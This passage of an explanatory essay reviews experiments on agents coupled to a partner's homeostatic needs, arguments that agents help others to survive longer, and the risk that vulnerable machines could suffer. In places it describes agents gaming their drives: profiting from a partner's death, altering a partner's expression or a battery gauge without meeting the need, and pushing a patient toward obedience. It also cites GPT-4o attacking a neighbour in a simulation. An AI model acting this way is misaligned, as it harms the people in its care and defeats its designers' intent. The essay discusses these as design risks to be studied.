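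Suppose each agent's drive is the square of its shortfall of food, and one agent has a portion worth 2 units. Its partner is 6 units short. Passing the portion reduces the partner's drive from 36 to 16, which is worth 20w to the agent that gives it up:

| Agent's own shortfall | Reward for eating | Reward for passing | Passing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20w | w is above 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 20w | w is above 0.6 |
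| 6 | 20 | 20w | w is above 1 |

With a weight of 0.5, the agent shares only in the top row, so it becomes less generous as it gets hungrier. If the drive is instead the plain shortfall, eating is worth 2 and passing is worth 2w in every row, so the agent never shares unless its partner's need counts for more than its own.

The agent can't gain by hurting its partner and then relieving it, because the penalty for the harm is at least as large as the reward for the relief. But it can gain from the partner's death if its drive no longer counts a dead partner's need. In that case, the death of a partner that is 6 units short lowers the drive by 36w, and the agent receives that reduction as a reward. To prevent this, the designer has to keep counting the dead partner's need or penalise the death.

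### Two monkeys and a mesh

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, based their simplest environment on experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal. He separated pairs of capuchin monkeys with a mesh and gave only one monkey in each pair access to food, which it shared. In the simulation, one agent, the possessor, can eat or pass food at each step, while its partner can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with 10 per cent probability at each step and stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

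A possessor that cares only about its own energy should always eat, because eating guarantees high energy, whereas passing leaves a 10 per cent chance of dropping from high to low. Yoshida and Man compared four agents: this selfish one, one that could also observe its partner's energy, one that was coupled to its partner with a weight of 0.5 but couldn't observe the partner's energy, and one that was coupled and could observe it. They gave each agent a neural network with memory and trained it with *proximal policy optimisation*, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They repeated the training 20 times.

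The selfish agent rarely passed food, and the agent that could only observe its partner did no better. Both coupled agents learned to keep the pair alive. The one that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, while the one that could see its partner's energy was more selective.

Yoshida and Man then made helping harder. In a corridor of five squares, the partner was stuck at the left end and the food was at the right, so the possessor had to carry food across and hand it over. In another environment, both agents moved around an open field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move. An injured agent would die in about 300 steps unless the other brought it food. Again, only coupled agents helped. In one example, an agent collected a pellet, returned to its immobilised partner and fed it until it could move again.

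In these tests, the simulator gave the possessor its partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked whether the agent could work it out from outward signs. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy through a fixed formula, which was the same for both. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner. The table gives the average number of steps that the pair survived in the corridor:

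| What the possessor had | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Saw the energy level inferred from it | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the inferred level | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, and saw the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled, and saw the inferred level | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An agent that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts 333 steps in this corridor, so the partners of the uncoupled agents probably starved at about the same rate as they would have alone. Surprisingly, coupling helped even when the possessor had not learned to read expressions. Yoshida and Man don't know why. An untrained network may still produce a number that changes with the partner's energy, and in some runs feeding the partner may have happened to lower that number. The results varied widely between runs, which fits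 this explanation.

Reading others this way works only if they express their needs as the agent does. That assumption is reasonable for two identical programs but not for a robot and a person. A more capable agent could also reduce its drive by changing another's expression without meeting the need behind it, just as the delivery robot could tamper with its own battery gauge. It might cheer up a patient without treating him, or look away from him. In the corridor, the agent could change its partner's expression only by feeding it.

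### Opening up the mechanism

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a hand-written controller that doesn't learn and is small enough to inspect. It predicts the results of possible actions and scores them only by its own predicted condition. Its partner's shortfall can enter that condition with a weight λ, which plays the role of w. In a one-step test, the agent started with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent ate its food when λ was below about 0.91 and gave it away when λ was higher. Eating left the agent at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19, while sharing left them at 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent ended with 0.25 less energy when it helped.

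In a longer test, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. It helped every time Sanyal coupled it to its partner, and never when it only observed the partner. The helping stopped when he cut the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy, although the planner and the possible actions stayed the same. Nothing in the simulation was random, so these results are exact for one design and don't estimate how often such agents help.

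Scarcity also prevented helping. When the agents used little energy, a λ of 0.25 was enough to make the agent help. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy and food less nourishing, the agent didn't help at any of the weights he tried, up to 1. So coupling was least effective when the partner was in the most danger. A higher weight might have changed this, but an agent that gives away food it needs may soon be unable to help anyone.

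### Was vulnerability necessary?

Both sets of experiments support the claim that observing a need is different from having a reason to relieve it. But the designers largely built this result in. Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner does not enter his agent's score, and that observation might be enough in a richer system. Yoshida and Man's observing agent received the same reward as the selfish one, so it had no obvious use for what it saw.

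The uncoupled agent did have one possible reason to help, because its partner's starvation ended the run for both. This was a weak incentive, since the agent was rewarded for reducing drive and had nothing to gain by continuing once it was at its set point. A reward of 1 per step alive would give it a stronger incentive. With Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, a possessor that let its partner starve after about 20 steps would collect a discounted reward of roughly 18, while one that alternated between eating and passing food could keep both alive indefinitely and collect 100. An uncoupled agent might well learn to share for that reward. Yoshida and Man didn't try it, and Sanyal deliberately let his agent continue after its partner died.

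The agents helped because their designers added a partner's need to their drive. Self-maintenance was not enough, since the agents that let their partners starve also had needs of their own. It may not have been necessary either. Yoshida and Man's coupled reward is the agent's own reward plus w times the reward its partner would get for feeling better. In the numerical example, deleting the agent's own part would leave an agent that had no needs of its own and always passed the food, because its own hunger was the only thing competing with its partner's.

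Sanyal argues that his coupling is more than a renamed bonus for helping, because the partner's need changes the agent's own regulation before the agent scores any action. This describes the mechanism fairly, and cutting the connection showed that the agent depended on it. But the designer still added the concern for the partner. Crable's description of Damasio's patented idea raises a similar doubt. The machine would try to keep certain "health" variables in balance, and undesired actions would upset them. Somebody would have to decide which actions were undesired, and a penalty for those actions could have much the same effect.

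A better argument for vulnerability is that it could help a machine understand others. The agent in the 2025 experiment learned to infer its partner's condition by learning only about its own. People seem to do something similar when they wince at another person's injury. But a machine could also learn what hurts people from their reports, without assuming that its body resembles theirs.

### Helping others in order to last longer

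The 2023 article starts from feeling, but in their 2025 paper Christov-Moore and colleagues add an argument that doesn't need a designer to connect one agent's drive to another's. They argue that a long-lived agent needs to keep its options open, and other agents can expand or close off those options. Partners can pool resources, share information and achieve things that none could achieve alone. Harming them may bring a quick gain, but it leaves the agent with fewer ways to recover when something goes wrong. Over a long enough period, the agent should therefore learn to protect others' ability to act.

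The argument is limited to settings where agents depend on each other enough and one agent's gain isn't simply another's loss, and these are substantial limits. If two robots will fail without the only charger, each has a reason to keep the other away from it. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4o mostly attacked its neighbour when neither had a source of energy. Tierra's parasites depended entirely on their hosts but still crowded them out, because no parasite gained by sparing a host that the next one would exploit anyway.

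Care of this kind also lasts only while the other is useful. Suppose helping a damaged robot uses 3 units of energy, and the robot may one day return a favour worth 10. Helping is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 30 per cent, but not if the robot is beyond repair or a new one would make a better partner. Christov-Moore and colleagues give eldercare as one of the jobs for which trustworthy machines are needed, but a man with advanced dementia may never do anything for the machine that looks after him. His family or the company that owns the machine could reward it for good care, but the machine would then depend on them rather than on him.

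They answer that the line between an agent and its surroundings can move. An agent controls its own body imperfectly, so it may come to treat other reliable and well-coordinated parts of the world as extensions of itself. They suggest this explains why social animals quickly identify with others who imitate them or move in time with them. Coordination could then lead by a "slippery slope" to care that doesn't depend on calculating future favours.

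This is an interesting hypothesis about how attachment begins, but it makes belonging depend on reliability and coordination. A patient who refuses his medicine or changes his mind is less predictable than one who obeys. An agent that wanted more influence over the future might prefer the obedient patient, or try to make the other one more obedient. Caring for someone as a person includes respecting choices that interfere with one's own plans, and the argument so far gives no reason to expect that respect from such an agent.

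Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the coupling experiments as support. The experiments do fit the idea that an agent whose self includes a partner will help that partner, but Yoshida and Man built in that extended self by coupling the agents with a weight of 0.5. No agent developed it through long experience of working together. An experimenter could test the argument by leaving out the coupling, rewarding agents for survival, and varying how much they need each other. After training, the experimenter could make one partner unable to help and see whether the other still helped it.

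Even if coupling works, a designer still has to decide whom to include. A robot coupled only to its owner may take a stranger's food to feed the owner. If it were coupled to everyone, the needs of a city full of hungry people could outweigh its own need for charge, and it would soon stop working. Parents and charities face a similar problem, and they rely on judgments about fairness and responsibility as well as on sympathy. A designer can record such a judgment as a weight in a formula, but has to reach it some other way.

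### A pet behind a fence

An agent may also do something like helping without responding to anyone's distress. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent seeks variety in its actions and, with weight β, unpredictability in the states that follow. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave such an agent a pet that moved at random and a fence that the agent could open or close, and they counted the pet's position as part of the state. When β was zero, the fence was open about half the time, since the agent gained only from varying its own actions. When unpredictability counted as much as variety of action, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time.

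The agent gave up some of its own variety in exchange, because keeping the fence open meant rarely using the option to close it. The gain from the pet's variety outweighed this loss. If the pet has two equally likely next squares when it is shut in and eight when it is free, opening the fence adds β(ln 8 − ln 2), or about 1.39β, at every step.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. The pet does benefit if it likes having room, even though nobody wrote its welfare into the objective. But the agent's score depends on the pet's unpredictability, not its freedom. A pet that always walked straight to its bowl would add nothing to the score, however much it wanted to get out. A paper bag blowing in the wind could raise the score as well as an animal could. If the open fence led to a busy road, the agent would have a reason to close it only because a dead pet no longer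 moves unpredictably.

The result is still a useful contrast with coupling, which relieves distress but may leave the partner dependent. A carer coupled to a patient's hunger could satisfy its drive by feeding him indefinitely, even if he would rather learn to cook. An agent that valued the patient's range of choices would have some reason to teach him to cook. To use this idea safely, a designer would need to measure the choices actually open to the patient rather than how randomly he behaves.

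### Could vulnerable machines suffer?

If vulnerability makes feeling possible, as Man and Damasio suggest it might, building vulnerable machines could create beings that suffer. According to *Artificial consciousness*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. His 2021 article "Artificial Suffering" proposes four conditions for suffering. The system has to be conscious, experience itself as a self, have states that it experiences as bad, and be unable to see those states as mere representations.

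Man and Damasio's robot would be designed to meet something close to the third condition, since damage is supposed to be bad for it. It would also need a model of its own body. Whether it would be conscious is unknown, but Metzinger's moratorium covers research that knowingly risks producing consciousness as well as research that aims to produce it. Man and Damasio hope for machines with equivalents of feeling, so their project seems likely to fall under the moratorium.

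Software can also repeat a harm many times. In Yoshida and Man's simplest environment, a partner that nobody feeds starves within about 20 steps on average, and each training run lasted 25,000 steps. A selfish possessor could starve its partner more than a thousand times in one run. We have no reason to think a program with two energy states minds this. But if a system did mind, training it this way would be terrible, and the researchers might not know anything was wrong.

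Neither the agent's behaviour nor its reward would show whether it feels anything. Lowering all the parcel robot's rewards left its choice of route unchanged, so the sign of a reward isn't evidence of pain or comfort. Metzinger, along with Agarwal and Edelman, has also discussed whether a system could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in a state like those that Buddhist meditators describe. That might be the kindest design, but it is hard to reconcile with Man and Damasio's idea, which relies on damage mattering to the machine, because the robot would have to protect itself from harm while experiencing that harm with equanimity.

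Heylighen thinks that feeling requires the embodied vulnerability of a living system, one that has to keep producing itself, so a language model can't suffer, however fluently it describes its feelings. Soft robots that repair themselves come closer to meeting this condition, and artificial cells come closer still, so his view is less reassuring about them. But he doesn't claim that vulnerability alone is sufficient for feeling, and plants are vulnerable too.

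On a stricter view, a simulated need harms no one, because nobody is hungry when a variable called "energy" falls, even if the program treats the fall as bad. Sanyal also says that his agents are not evidence of empathy, consciousness or moral status. The stricter view is very plausible for programs as simple as his. It is harder to be confident about a large system that models itself and organises everything it does around its own condition. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on how a system is organised would not rule out that such a system is conscious just because it runs on a computer.

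The stricter view also weakens the case for making agents vulnerable. Simulated needs were enough to produce helping in these experiments, which suggests that helping doesn't require a machine that can really be hurt. Real empathy may require such a machine, but then its builders can't promise that it won't suffer. For a care robot, the safer choice at present is to put the patient's needs into the objective and give the robot no more needs of its own than the job requires.
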